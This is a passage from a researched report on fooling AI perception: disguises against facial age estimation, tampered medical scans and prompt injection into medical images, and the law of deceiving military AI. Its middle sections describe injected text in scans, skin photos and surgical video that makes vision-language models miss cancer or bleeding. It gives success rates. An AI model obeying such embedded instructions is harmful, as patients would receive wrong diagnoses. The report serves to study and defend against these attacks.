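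The models were also poor at recognising minors in the original pictures. The set contained 168 people under 18, but DEX judged only 57 of the 329 faces to be under 18. Even if it was right about all 57, it mistook at least 111 minors for adults. MiVOLO, which judged the most faces to be under 18, still missed at least 42. A flip rate excludes these children because it counts only faces that a model originally judged to be under 18.

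Makeup left the average estimated age almost unchanged, but it flipped 37% of the "under 18" verdicts. Shen and colleagues think that it selectively pushes faces near the threshold above it. But redrawing a face with an image editor may itself shift the estimate up or down more or less at random. Some estimates would then rise above 18 and others would fall below it, and the flip rate counts only the first group. A control in which the editor redrew each face without adding anything would have helped distinguish these explanations. Random shifts can't explain the beard result as easily, because beards raised the estimate by 3.6 years on average.

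Sarridis and colleagues used an age threshold of 13, the minimum on Instagram and Facebook. They took children's faces from three public datasets and digitally drew beard stubble, a moustache, eye makeup or lipstick on them. The drawings were deliberately crude. Across seven models and the three datasets, the average flip rate was 21% for stubble, 10% for lipstick, 5% for eye makeup and 2.5% for the moustache.

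The table gives the share of children aged 6 to 12 in one dataset, UTKFace, whom each model correctly judged to be under 13.

| Model | Unaltered | Stubble | Lipstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiVOLO | 80.4% | 31.3% | 70.5% |
| ViT-Age | 84.9% | 53.3% | 81.8% |
| MetaCLIP2 | 67.7% | 55.2% | 58.2% |
| SigLIP2 | 70.7% | 57.2% | 42.8% |
| FairFace | 83.7% | 68.7% | 79.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 96.2% | 80.3% | 86.0% |
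| LLaVA-1.6 | 98.0% | 91.0% | 94.7% |

At the rates in the first row, an age check that uses MiVOLO would recognise 804 of 1,000 such children as underage without any disguise and wrongly admit the other 196. With drawn stubble, it would recognise 313 and admit 687. The flip rate of 61% means that the stubble gets about 490 of the original 804 admitted, which accounts for almost all of the change. The stubble therefore made almost no child look younger to the model. On average, it raised the model's age estimate by 7.1 years.

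LLaVA-1.6, a general vision-language model from 2024, was the least affected model in all three datasets. In this one it would recognise 910 children in 1,000 instead of 980, and in another it would recognise only 2 fewer in 1,000. The researchers asked it how old each person looked. They can't say whether its training data, its design or something else protects it. A model that guessed low for everyone would also do well here, because the altered faces all belonged to children. LLaVA-1.6 had the lowest average error on a mixed set of younger and older faces (3.2 years), which makes that explanation less likely, but the researchers don't report how many people over 13 it would have turned away.

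MiVOLO is the only model tested in both studies, and its results agree fairly well. In Shen and colleagues' study, adding a beard changed 52% of its classifications at an age threshold of 18. In Sarridis and colleagues' study, adding stubble changed 43% to 61% at a threshold of 13, depending on the dataset.

### Which children, and how realistic?

Sarridis and colleagues broke down their results by sex and ethnicity for one dataset, in which the children were 3 to 9 years old. Averaged over the seven models, stubble flipped 24.0% of verdicts on Indian children and 23.7% on Black children, compared with 17.7% on White and 13.9% on East Asian children. Every alteration affected girls more than boys, though often only slightly. Stubble flipped 19.2% of verdicts on girls and 17.9% on boys, lipstick 10.2% and 7.8%, and eye makeup 4.8% and 2.4%. The paper gives no margins of error for these breakdowns,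 so the small gap between girls and boys for stubble may be due to chance. The gap between ethnic groups is larger. If it also appears in commercial checks, those checks protect some groups of children less than others against the same disguise.

Both teams altered photographs digitally rather than photographing children in real makeup or false beards. Shen and colleagues did this to avoid experimenting on minors. Real cosmetics may work better or worse than digital edits, depending on light, angle and skin. The adversarial T-shirts described earlier did worse in physical tests than in digital ones, but crude drawings on a face may understate how well a real disguise works. When Sarridis and colleagues used an image generator to make the alterations look real, the flip rate rose from 21% to 36% for beards and from 2.5% to 16% for moustaches, though the generator may also have changed other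 parts of the face.

Both studies were also limited to testing models on their own, with single pictures. A commercial age check may use video or account activity, so these results don't show how many disguised children would get past the whole system.

### What children say they do

Surveys suggest that disguises are a rare way of getting past an age check. For *The Online Safety Act* (2026), the charity Internet Matters surveyed 1,270 UK children aged 9 to 16 in September and October 2025, soon after new child-safety rules took effect. In the previous two months, 32% had got around an age check. The most common methods were entering a false date of birth (13%) and using someone else's login (9%). Only 3% had used a random photograph to pass a face check.

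The reports of drawn facial hair come from focus groups with 23 children and 21 parents, held in February 2026. One mother had caught her 12-year-old son drawing a moustache on his face, and said the check "verified him as 15 years old". The story spread widely, including in the Fortune article *Gen Alpha is using makeup to pass age verification tech online* (Gioino, 2026). But the moustache may have made no difference. Another 12-year-old told Internet Matters that a face check on the gaming platform Roblox had put him at 15 with no disguise, and in Sarridis and colleagues' test on UTKFace, MiVOLO classified slightly more children as underage with a drawn moustache than without one.

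BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a larger survey for the UK government, suggests that disguises are rare. Of the 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 it covers, 39% had at some point got around an age check, mostly one that only asked for a date of birth or a tick in a box. About 24% of all the children had done it by posing as someone else, and 6% of those, or about 1.4% of the total, had used altered images or disguises. However, only 26% of the children had ever come across a face check. According to PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks*, a study by the UK regulator Ofcom found that 5% of children had bypassed age gates. The results probably differ so much because the surveys counted different things over different periods.

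*Response to Internet Matters report* (2026), by AVPA, the trade association for age-check companies, defends the technology. It argues, fairly, that a false date of birth is no evidence against face checks, because a site that accepts a false date has not installed face checks. It argues less convincingly that a drawn moustache should not defeat credible "liveness detection", and blames poor installations where it does. Liveness detection tests whether the camera is pointed at a live person instead of a photograph or a video-game character, so a child with a drawn moustache should pass.

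The surveys measure how often children try a disguise, and the two laboratory studies estimate how often a disguise would work. Few children have reason to try one while they can get in by entering a false date of birth. That may soon change, because the UK government plans to make social media companies keep out under-16s, possibly from 2027. Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) concludes that no single method eliminates the risk of circumvention, and argues for several layers of protection, including in app stores and on devices.

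### Remedies and their cost to adults

Sarridis and colleagues tried training on altered images. They left each of the seven models unchanged and trained a small additional classifier on the numbers the model extracts from a face. The training set included altered faces equal in number to 1% of the underage examples. With ordinary training, the classifier built on MiVOLO recognised 59% of children under the most damaging alteration. With BPA, which groups similar images and gives more weight to groups that are hard to classify, it recognised 93%. The flip rate for stubble fell from about 34% to 4%.

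These figures cover only children, so they don't show how the remedy affects adults. A classifier that called every face underage would score 100%. Training a model to disregard stubble also takes away a real sign of adulthood, so young men with actual stubble might be misclassified as underage. The test used the same four alterations as the training, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle a disguise that wasn't in its training data.

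Software can remove makeup from a photograph before an age model processes it, without changing the model itself. In *DiffClean*, Gavas, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator to produce the same face without makeup. They tested it on 2,556 photographs with digitally added makeup, using MiVOLO to estimate ages. The share of people correctly classified as minors or adults rose from 82.8% to 88.6%.

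After removal, the share of people aged 20 to 29 whom MiVOLO placed in the right age group fell from 76% to 65%. In a closer look at that group, Gavas and colleagues found that removal reduced overestimated ages from 64 to 45 but raised underestimated ages from 24 to 51. They don't report how many of those adults' estimates fell below 18, which would get them turned away. The method also leaves traces of very heavy makeup, and the researchers did not test it on false beards.

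The simplest remedy is a higher threshold. POST notes that services that must keep out under-18s commonly set a "challenge age" of 25 and ask anyone who looks younger for other proof. The margin is meant to absorb ordinary errors, but it also helps against disguises. Suppose a model correctly judges an undisguised girl to be 17. Shen and colleagues' four changes added 7.7 years on average, which would take her to 24.7, just short of 25. But many faces would gain more than the average, and for one of the eight models the average was 11.8 years.

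This margin inconveniences adults even when no child attempts a disguise. With it, even a perfect age estimator would stop everyone aged 18 to 24, who would then have to show an identity document, use a payment card or give up. Some of them have no suitable document, and others don't want to hand one to a pornography site.

The remedy works less well for lower age limits. With a minimum age of 13, a seven-year margin would put the threshold at 20 and block every teenager who is entitled to use the service. Teenagers also find it harder to prove their age in other ways. Ofcom points out that credit-card checks won't work for 16- and 17-year-olds, who would be allowed on social media under the planned UK rules.

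Choosing a better model may be the cheapest improvement, since LLaVA-1.6 and MiVOLO performed very differently. To choose, a buyer would need test results on disguised faces. A later section covers official evaluations and ISO/IEC 27566, the international standard for age checks.

### When a child loses protection

A child who arrives in a country alone and passes for an adult loses protection, rather than gaining access to something as on a website. In July 2025 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, announced that it would use facial age estimation on asylum seekers whose age is in doubt. According to *Asylum by Algorithm* (2026), an investigation by the journalism group Lighthouse Reports, the Home Office has since signed a contract with Cognitec, a German face-recognition company. POST says the Home Office planned to test the technology in 2026 and possibly use it in an advisory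 role from 2027.

Any mistakes the system makes about these children are ordinary errors, not the result of an attack. They have not altered their faces, and nobody has interfered with the camera or the software. Shen and colleagues' models made the same kind of errors on unaltered photographs.

Lighthouse Reports obtained a leaked Home Office evaluation of products from seven companies. Even the best product tended to overestimate teenagers' ages, and on average it judged 17-year-olds to be 18 or over. It did worse on female faces, and its error rate for people from sub-Saharan Africa was double that of other groups. For sub-Saharan girls the average error was 4.6 years, enough for a 14-year-old to be judged an adult. Sub-Saharan Africans were also the largest group whose age officials questioned in 2025.

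Cognitec's product may not have been the best in that evaluation. The journalists analysed its results in test data that NIST, the US standards institute, published in April 2026. In photographs taken at the US border, the system judged more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds to be adults. Across all four of NIST's datasets, it judged more than half of 16-year-old West Africans to be adults, compared with less than a quarter of 16-year-old Eastern Europeans.

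A child wrongly judged to be an adult may have to share a bedroom with adult strangers, and may be detained or removed from the country. The Home Office says the software is an "assistive tool" that "does not overrule human judgement". Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch told Lighthouse Reports that this is little reassurance, because people tend to trust a computer's result over their own judgement. An officer who is unsure about a 16-year-old, and then reads that she is probably 19, can disagree with the software but has little basis for doing so.

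Human Rights Watch's *UK Plans AI Experiment on Children Seeking Asylum* (2025) also argues that the technology was never meant for these children. Trauma, hunger, lack of sleep and a sea crossing can change a child's face. The Home Office's own evaluation found signs that this kind of ageing affects accuracy, but could not test it systematically. Tim Cole, a medical statistician, sat on the committee that advised the Home Office on age assessment. The department disbanded the committee days before the announcement, and Cole suspects it did so because the members "would have been quite damning".

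The present system works poorly, which weakens the critics' case. POST reports that officials dealt with 6,400 age cases in the year to March 2026 and initially judged 43% of the people to be adults. Of those they judged to be adults in the second half of 2025, 17% later turned out to be children. If that rate held for the whole year, officials wrongly treated about 470 children as adults, not counting those whose cases nobody corrected. Even software with large errors could improve on these decisions. To find out whether it does, the Home Office would have to test the software and its officers on the same people, and check whether officers do better with the software's estimate than without it.

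A safety margin would also help here. Human Rights Watch notes that shops and websites that tried the technology set it to flag anyone who looked under 25, because it struggles to tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. The Home Office could tell officers to disregard any estimate below 25. But the software would then be of no use for most people whose age is in dispute, and officials would have to decide those cases another way. If they simply treated everyone below the margin as a child, they would house some adults with children, which POST lists as a danger in itself.

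## Can injury or illness be hidden from a medical AI, or invented?

Doctors in a crowded emergency department sort patients by how urgently they need help, a process called triage. Their view of an injury determines whom they treat first and whom they send home, and after a disaster it can determine whom rescuers keep searching for. Software that reads scans, skin photographs or surgical video can contribute to these decisions. If someone alters what the software perceives, it can miss a real injury or report one that doesn't exist. (In war, an injury can also give a fighter legal protection, which the next section covers.)

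Suppose a hospital has one free surgeon and two patients, a man who is bleeding internally and a woman with a bruised rib. If someone erases the bleeding from his scan, he may go home and die. If someone instead adds bleeding to her scan, she may have an operation she doesn't need, and the wait may harm him even though his own scan is accurate.

### Who would want to alter a medical image?

In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) argued that health care was a likely place for adversarial examples to move from research into practice, because so much money depends on the software's output. They had already fooled three accurate image classifiers. One classified a mole as benign with more than 99% confidence, then as malignant with 100% confidence after they changed the image in a way no person could see.

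Most of the motives Finlayson and colleagues described were financial. An insurer might pay to remove a mole only if a classifier judges it malignant, which would tempt a dishonest dermatologist to alter the photograph. A drug company could alter the images taken after treatment to make a trial look successful. The researchers knew of no such attack in actual health care, but they cited ordinary medical fraud, which they put at $250 billion, as evidence that the incentives already existed.

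Some doctors might deceive the software for a patient's sake, for instance to get pain relief that an algorithm would wrongly refuse. Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, replied that adversarial examples can closely resemble workarounds that fix a system's mistakes, and that the article's recommendations might do more harm than good. Knowles (2026), in *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*, describes a recent case that shows why a doctor might be tempted. A pilot programme in Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, refused an 83-year-old man a steroid injection for back pain three times, and after the third refusal he learned that an AI had made the decision. Nobody in this case altered an image, but a doctor who did so to get him the injection might be correcting a wrong.

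### Tumours added and removed

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) used an image generator to add lung cancer to CT scans (three-dimensional X-ray images) or remove it. Three radiologists then read 80 scans without knowing that 60 were altered. They diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added tumours, and found none in 81 of 90 readings of scans with tumours removed. They made one mistake in 60 readings of the untouched scans. They judged that a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

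An AI model that had won a $1 million competition for lung-cancer diagnosis did about as badly. It found cancer in all 30 scans with added tumours and missed it in 26 of the 30 scans with tumours removed. The paper states that the attack fooled the AI every time, but its results table shows the four exceptions.

The radiologists then read 20 more scans, this time knowing about the attack. According to the paper's introduction, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added tumours and 87% of those with tumours removed. The results section gives 70% and 90%, which is what you get by counting the AI as a fourth reader that was always fooled. The lower figures better measure the warning's effect, since only the radiologists received it, but each is based on just 15 readings.

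Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, tested similar attacks on mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. Their own AI model had correctly classified 363 test images, but it changed its diagnosis on 69.1% of them after the researchers altered them. It missed the cancer in 42 of the 44 images altered to hide it, and wrongly diagnosed cancer in 209 of the 319 altered to show it.

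It is debatable whether the AI made a mistake in these cases. A mammogram from which someone has convincingly erased a tumour no longer shows one, so "no cancer" is a reasonable reading of the image even though the woman has cancer. The model is in the same position as the models that called an acne drug safe in pregnancy because they perceived a different product. A more accurate classifier would not solve this problem.

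### Can radiologists spot the fakes?

Zhou and colleagues also asked five breast radiologists to pick out the fakes from 436 mammograms, half of them altered. The radiologists recognised between 29% and 71% of the fakes, and the more experienced ones did no better. The radiologists then studied 100 pairs of real and altered images and tried again with a new set. Two improved, from 51% to 65% and from 35% to 51%. Two stayed about the same, and the least experienced fell from 44% to 27%. One of the two who improved also recognised fewer of the genuine images as real, down from 65% to 49%.

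Even the best of these results would help little in a hospital, where almost every image is genuine. Before the training, the best reader caught 71% of the fakes and wrongly rejected 6% of the genuine images. If one mammogram in 10,000 were altered, she would raise about 850 false alarms for each fake she caught.

AI can also generate a fake X-ray from scratch. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (Radiological Society of North America, 2026) reports a study, published by the society, in which 17 radiologists viewed 264 X-rays, half of them made by AI. Some of the fakes showed fractures. When the radiologists saw images made with ChatGPT without knowing the study's purpose, only 41% of them noticed that some were artificial. Once they knew, they distinguished real from fake with 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Four AI models scored between 57% and 85% on the same task,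 and GPT-4o, which had made the images, did best.

According to JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*, medical findings were about 92% accurate on both real and fake images, so the fakes were clinically convincing. The study's lead author told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that people could use such images in insurance claims and lawsuits, or to feign illness.

### Text that overrules the picture

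Words in a medical image can also mislead vision-language models. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested four models from 2024 on images from 18 cancer patients, including scans, skin photographs and tissue samples. They added instructions to overlook the disease, some of them hard for a person to see. The share of cancers the models missed rose from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 35% to 70% for Claude 3 Opus, from 22% to 89% for GPT-4o and from 41% to 92% for Reka Core.

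Every image showed cancer, so the study did not test whether text could make a model report cancer that wasn't there. Telling the models to behave ethically cut the attack's success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 65% to 28% but did not help the other three. Having a second copy of the model supervise the first did not help those three either.

Newer models did even worse in a harsher test. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on close-up photographs of 26 melanomas and 26 benign moles. The models classified 58% to 62% of the unaltered images correctly. When the researchers added one misleading word to the image or the file's metadata, accuracy fell to between 0% and 2%.

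The word always named the wrong diagnosis, so these scores mean that the models copied it almost every time. A real attacker would have to know the correct diagnosis to do as much damage, and Güler and colleagues describe their result as an upper bound. They did not test a neutral word or a correct one. Even without the attack, the models were barely better than chance, so they had little visual evidence to weigh against a label, and labels on medical images are usually right. Gemini missed 22 of the 26 melanomas without the attack, so relying on it for reassurance was already dangerous.

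Asking the models again would rarely have exposed the error. Without an attack, they gave inconsistent answers on 15% to 25% of images when asked three times. With the misleading word, they repeated the same wrong answer in 98% to 100% of cases, and on average their stated confidence did not fall. A patient could easily mistake this consistency for reliability.

### Bleeding during surgery

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested whether text added to surgical video could make models miss bleeding or report it when there was none. They used ten clips with bleeding and ten without. The table shows the share of clips each model judged correctly.

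| Model | Bleeding, no attack | Bleeding, text denies it | No bleeding, no attack | No bleeding, text asserts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 77% | 90% | 67% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 57% | 73% | 20% |
| o4-mini-high | 80% | 50% | 97% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 100% | 42% | 70% | 3% |

With so few clips, small differences between models are not strong evidence. But every model did worse in both directions, and Qwen reported bleeding in almost every clip that had none. In a wider test of eight surgical tasks, text that stayed in view throughout lowered accuracy more than text that appeared briefly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 80% to 71–73% with brief text and to 50% with constant text.

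The researchers also asked the models to describe the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before giving a verdict. These descriptions became less accurate too. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues conclude that the text disrupts perception instead of just overriding the final decision. That would make this attack different from the misleading sign that turned DriveLM towards pedestrians it had correctly identified. However, a model may also take its answer from the text and write a description to fit, so the less accurate descriptions don't prove that perception was disrupted.

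A surgeon watching the same video would probably notice the bleeding anyway. An attack on software that counts surgical sponges is more worrying, because staff might rely on it to track objects they can no longer see. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues warn that such an attack could lead staff to leave items inside a patient.

None of these studies tested an attack on a system that finds casualties from a drone or sorts them by urgency. The bleeding test comes closest, but it used video from inside the body, so we can infer little from it about how software would assess injured people seen from the air. Someone may have demonstrated such an attack elsewhere.

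### Two checks on the same picture

A medical system can compare two diagnoses and alert a doctor when they disagree. Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled or Independent?*, tested this idea on a system for detecting skin cancer. One part finds the five photographs in a collection that are most similar to the patient's and takes their majority diagnosis. The other, a vision-language model, examines the patient's photograph and the similar cases.

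If the only possible verdicts are "cancer" and "not cancer", two parts that are both wrong must agree, and the system raises no alarm. The share of faulty cases that the comparison can catch is therefore

cases with exactly one part wrong / cases with at least one part wrong.

When the photograph contained misleading text, at least one part was wrong in about 77% of cases and both were wrong in 55%. The two parts therefore disagreed in 22% of cases, so comparing them exposed 29% of the faulty cases (22/77).

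This version searched for similar cases using a close-up of the lesion, in which the search tool could still read the text. When the system searched with the whole photograph instead, shrinking it to the size the tool accepts made the text too small to read. At least one part was then wrong in about 81% of cases, but both parts were wrong in only 35%, so the comparison caught 57% of the faulty cases. Errors were at least as frequent as with the close-up, but the comparison caught more of them.

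Paul and colleagues used two small open vision-language models, so the percentages may not apply to larger ones. Two wrong answers must agree in any system with only two possible verdicts.

### What a check on an image's origin achieves

Many people can access a medical image between the scan and the diagnosis. In a covert test in a working hospital, Mirsky and colleagues intercepted and altered CT scans on the internal network, which did not encrypt them. The hospital's software supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told them that its hospitals did not use encryption because it was "not common practice". Staff may also have access, and a patient planning insurance fraud might alter her own scan. Clusmann and colleagues add that hospitals receive images from outside clinics and may send them to outside companies that run the models. Misleading text can also end up in an image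 by accident, for example as a label left over from a teaching file.

One remedy is to check whether an image has changed since the scanner made it. Finlayson and colleagues proposed that hospitals compute a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the whole file, at the moment of capture. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash, so if the hash of the file that reaches the AI doesn't match the original, the file has changed. The hospital has to store the original hash where an attacker can't replace it. A digital signature makes this easier, because the scanner signs the image with a secret key and nobody without the key can produce a valid signature for an altered version.

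The standard file format for medical images already allowed digital signatures in 2019, but Mirsky and colleagues had not seen a hospital system use them. In 2026, RSNA still recommended signing images when they are captured, among other safeguards.

A valid signature shows that the file is unchanged, but the picture can still mislead. Finlayson and colleagues note that rotating an image can change a classifier's output, and that a dermatologist can hold the camera at any angle. Her photograph would carry a valid signature even if she chose the angle to deceive the classifier. Signatures also don't help people who send ordinary phone pictures to a chatbot. Hospitals have good reasons to crop or compress images, and each new version would need its own signature from a trusted program.

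Other researchers look for signs of tampering in how a model responds to an image. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports unusually high detection rates in radiology, even against attackers who know the model's internals. It also reports failed attempts to craft an attack that evades the method, though these don't prove that no such attack exists. A method that detects adversarial noise may also miss a realistic tumour that someone has added to a scan.

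### When would a clinician notice?

A clinician is most likely to notice an attack that fools only the machine. In *CAMEO* (2026), a small change to the pixels cut one skin classifier's accuracy from 84.8% to 8.5%. A dermatologist would presumably still see the original skin conditions in the altered photographs and could question the classifier's diagnoses. This protection disappears if the software decides which images a doctor looks at, or if a patient consults a chatbot alone. A doctor is also less likely to catch a wrong diagnosis that is believable, which is the attacker's aim in *When Background Matters* (2026).

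Some software highlights the parts of an image that influenced its diagnosis, which might help a doctor notice that something is wrong. *Secure Diagnostics* (2025) found that models more resistant to attack tended to highlight the actual fracture in X-rays. A less resistant model may highlight the wrong area even when nobody has altered the image, so a misplaced highlight is only weak evidence of an attack.

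When someone has convincingly changed the image itself, the doctor needs other evidence, such as symptoms, blood tests or earlier scans. Other evidence can help software too. *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems* found that a model given both the image and the written report stayed accurate under moderate attacks on the image, although some designs failed under stronger attacks. But if a radiologist wrote the report from an altered scan, the report would contain the same error.

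Hidden illness is probably harder to discover than invented illness, because a scan that seems normal often ends the investigation, and the patient may learn the truth only when she gets worse. If a scan seems to show cancer, doctors order more tests, and a biopsy should find healthy tissue if the tumour isn't real. An invented cancer can still do harm before anyone disproves it, and Mirsky and colleagues give the example of a political candidate who withdraws from an election after a false diagnosis.

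## Can a military system be deceived about who is protected?

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, forbids attacks on civilians, medical staff, and fighters who are wounded or surrendering. An AI that chooses or recommends targets can follow these rules only if it correctly identifies who is protected. An opponent could try to make it mistake civilians for soldiers and target them, or mistake soldiers for protected people and spare them while they attack. Lawyers have analysed both possibilities in detail, but nearly all their cases are hypothetical, and there seems to be no confirmed example from a real war.

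### What the software would have to recognise

The most basic rule is distinction. As *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains, the parties to a conflict must always distinguish combatants from civilians, and may directly attack only combatants. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Medical staff keep theirs as long as they do only medical work. A soldier gains protection when he surrenders, or when he is too badly wounded to fight and doesn't try to.

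These categories depend on what people are doing and what they intend, which a camera can't record directly. A man lying beside a rifle may be wounded or taking aim, and a woman carrying one may be a fighter or a farmer guarding her goats. Software has to rely on visible signs, such as a uniform, a weapon or a red cross, so an attacker can deceive it by changing only those signs. Poor training data can add to the problem. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, notes that developers sometimes have non-experts label their training images, which is risky for labels such as "combatant".

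The rule of proportionality also forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule on precautions requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians. Both rules appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States and Israel have not joined.

According to *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026), the legal test for a commander's decision is what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. If a deception would have fooled any reasonable commander, the side that fired may have killed civilians without breaking the law. The side that arranged the deception may then be the only one that can be held responsible.

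### Who has the attacker's duties?

*Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Kwik, 2024) describes a fictional massacre in which AI-controlled sentry guns in an occupied town shoot dozens of civilians on their way home from market. The victims are all carrying toy turtles, which the occupier's enemy made and handed out because the guns would mistake them for rifles. The turtles are based on a real 2017 experiment that tested an image classifier rather than a weapon. Researchers at MIT 3D-printed a turtle that Google's classifier labelled a rifle with about 90% certainty, even when they turned it around.

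The occupier owned the guns and switched them on, but its enemy made them fire at civilians. If the enemy had hacked the guns and aimed them itself, it would plainly be the attacker. A deceptive pattern gives the enemy much less control, so each side could deny being in charge. Kwik asks which side has the attacker's duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions. If the law doesn't settle this, both sides may neglect those duties.

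*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) notes, in slightly different wording, that the treaty defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". Handing out toys is not violent in itself. But lawyers faced the same problem with cyberattacks, and many came to accept that an act counts as an attack if it has violent effects. Kwik adds that whoever uses a countermeasure against an AI must also intend the violence, or be reasonably able to foresee it, for it to count as their attack.

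| Purpose of the countermeasure | Is it an attack by the party that uses it? |
|---|---|
| Turn the system's fire on its owner's forces | Yes |
| Turn the system's fire on civilians | Yes |
| Make the system waste its fire on anything else | Yes, if harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Make the system less accurate in general | Yes, if harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Hide soldiers or equipment from the system | Normally no |

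A soldier might wear adversarial clothing that an enemy tank fails to detect as a person. This deception reduces the tank's use of force and gets nobody shot, so it is normally a lawful ruse, like camouflage. Some lawyers would call it an attack if it seriously weakened the enemy's military capacity. Kwik thinks that label would make little practical difference, because merely hiding adds little risk for civilians. The soldier's side must still take constant care to spare civilians, and could not use a pattern that would obviously make the tank fire into a crowded street. But it doesn't have to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, as an attacker would.

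The turtle case has the opposite result. The enemy handed out the toys to make the occupier's guns shoot civilians, so handing them out was itself an attack. It broke the ban on targeting civilians and may have been a war crime. The occupier still has to monitor its guns, intervene when they go wrong and protect them against deceptions it could have foreseen and identified. It might be excused for the first deaths, but hardly for leaving the guns on afterwards.

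### Fire that has to land somewhere

Cases are harder when a party wants only to divert fire from itself and doesn't care where it lands. Kwik gives an example from the Second World War, when false British intelligence reports led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. The British presumably wanted only to protect their military sites. Under Kwik's test, a party that deceived an AI this way today would count as an attacker if it could foresee the civilian deaths, and would then have to consider whether those deaths were excessive.

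The *Oslo Manual*, a non-binding set of rules that experts published in 2020, is more lenient. It gives the attacker's duties to someone who interferes with a weapon intending to cause indiscriminate strikes, but suggests that those duties stay with the weapon's owner if the person only foresees such strikes. Kwik would transfer the duties in both cases, because people often can't see these patterns and even a careful owner can't take precautions against something it can't notice.

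Kwik's test might seem too broad. A smokescreen can also send a guided bomb into a village, yet armies have long treated smoke as defence. Kwik could reply that the bomb's owner knows about smoke and can allow for it. That answers the objection about smoke, but the result then depends on how well the owner could have spotted the deception, as well as on what the other side could foresee.

Consequences are also harder to foresee when the interference happens long before the system is used. Someone who corrupts an AI's training data may not know where or when the enemy will use the system, so Kwik thinks this is less likely to count as an attack. A hidden trigger that makes a trained system misbehave at a chosen moment is the most likely to count, because the attacker controls the timing. Uncomfortably, this means that corrupting a whole fleet in advance could carry lighter duties than deceiving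 one gun, even if it killed more people.

The test gives no clear answer when neither side can predict the outcome. Kwik acknowledges this for drone swarms, whose collective behaviour can be impossible to predict from that of a single drone. A false message to one drone might cause deaths that neither the sender nor the swarm's owner could have foreseen.

### False signs of protection

Perfidy means gaining an enemy's trust by pretending that the law protects you, with intent to betray that trust. Velenczei (2025), in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, quotes a treaty's examples, which include feigning surrender, wounds or civilian status, and misusing United Nations emblems. The treaty bans killing, injuring or capturing an enemy in this way. Ordinary tricks that confuse the enemy remain lawful.

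Courts have ruled on this kind of deception between humans. In 1972, Nigeria's Supreme Court held that rebels must not feign civilian status during military operations, according to the Case Matrix Network. The ban also helps protect people in later encounters. For example, soldiers who have been shot at from under a white flag may not respect the next one, even if the surrender is real.

White, Kwik and Velenczei (2026), in *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict*, apply the idea of perfidy to machines. In their hypothetical scenario, an AI surveillance system detects a convoy. The vehicles send recognised humanitarian codes, move like an evacuation convoy and match entries in a register of protected vehicles. The system classifies the convoy as medical, and a second system withholds fire. Minutes later, the uncrewed convoy launches armed drones that kill some of the defenders.

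White and colleagues call it perfidy when one system simulates a sign of protection, the simulation is designed to exploit how the other system recognises such signs, the other system holds back as the law requires, and the attacker uses this restraint to harm people. The intention has to come from the humans who design or direct the deceiving system. Their definition excludes cases where a system discovers the trick by itself and nobody foresaw it.

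White and colleagues point out that the more reliably an army's AI respects signs of protection, the easier it is to exploit, because an enemy can predict what it will do. Unlike soldiers, machines feel no pity for the wounded that an enemy could exploit, but White and colleagues argue that machines are still vulnerable because they follow the rule every time.

If the law allowed this trick, armies would have a reason to build systems that ignore medical signs, which would harm real patients. Trust in those signs could fall quickly. Suppose 20 genuine medical convoys cross an area in a month and the enemy sends one false convoy with the same signals. Any given convoy then has a 20/21, or about 95%, chance of being genuine. If the enemy sends 20 false ones, the chance falls to 50%, and a commander who has already lost soldiers may stop holding fire. White and colleagues worry about this partly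 because a trick that works on one system can be repeated against a whole fleet, whereas human perfidy needs a willing person each time.

A ban would let courts punish the deception and would deny armies an excuse for ignoring medical signs, but an enemy willing to break the law could still exploit the weakness.

### Can anyone betray a machine's trust?

The main objection is based on the treaty's wording, which refers to inviting an adversary's "confidence" and leading "him to believe" something. A classifier that withholds fire because it calculates that the convoy is probably medical has no confidence in this sense and believes nothing.

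Lawyers debated this question about computers before they debated it about AI. Price (2020) imagines malware that enters officials' pacemakers disguised as an update from the civilian manufacturer, then kills some of the officials. The pacemakers accept the update, but no person is deceived. A group of international experts split over whether such an attack would be perfidy.

In his 2024 article, Kwik preferred the view that the treaty refers to a human adversary and that machines cannot be fooled, since they only execute their programming. He thought the case for perfidy was stronger if a human operator called off a strike because of the false label. But two years later, he and his co-authors argued that the law does not require a human to be deceived.

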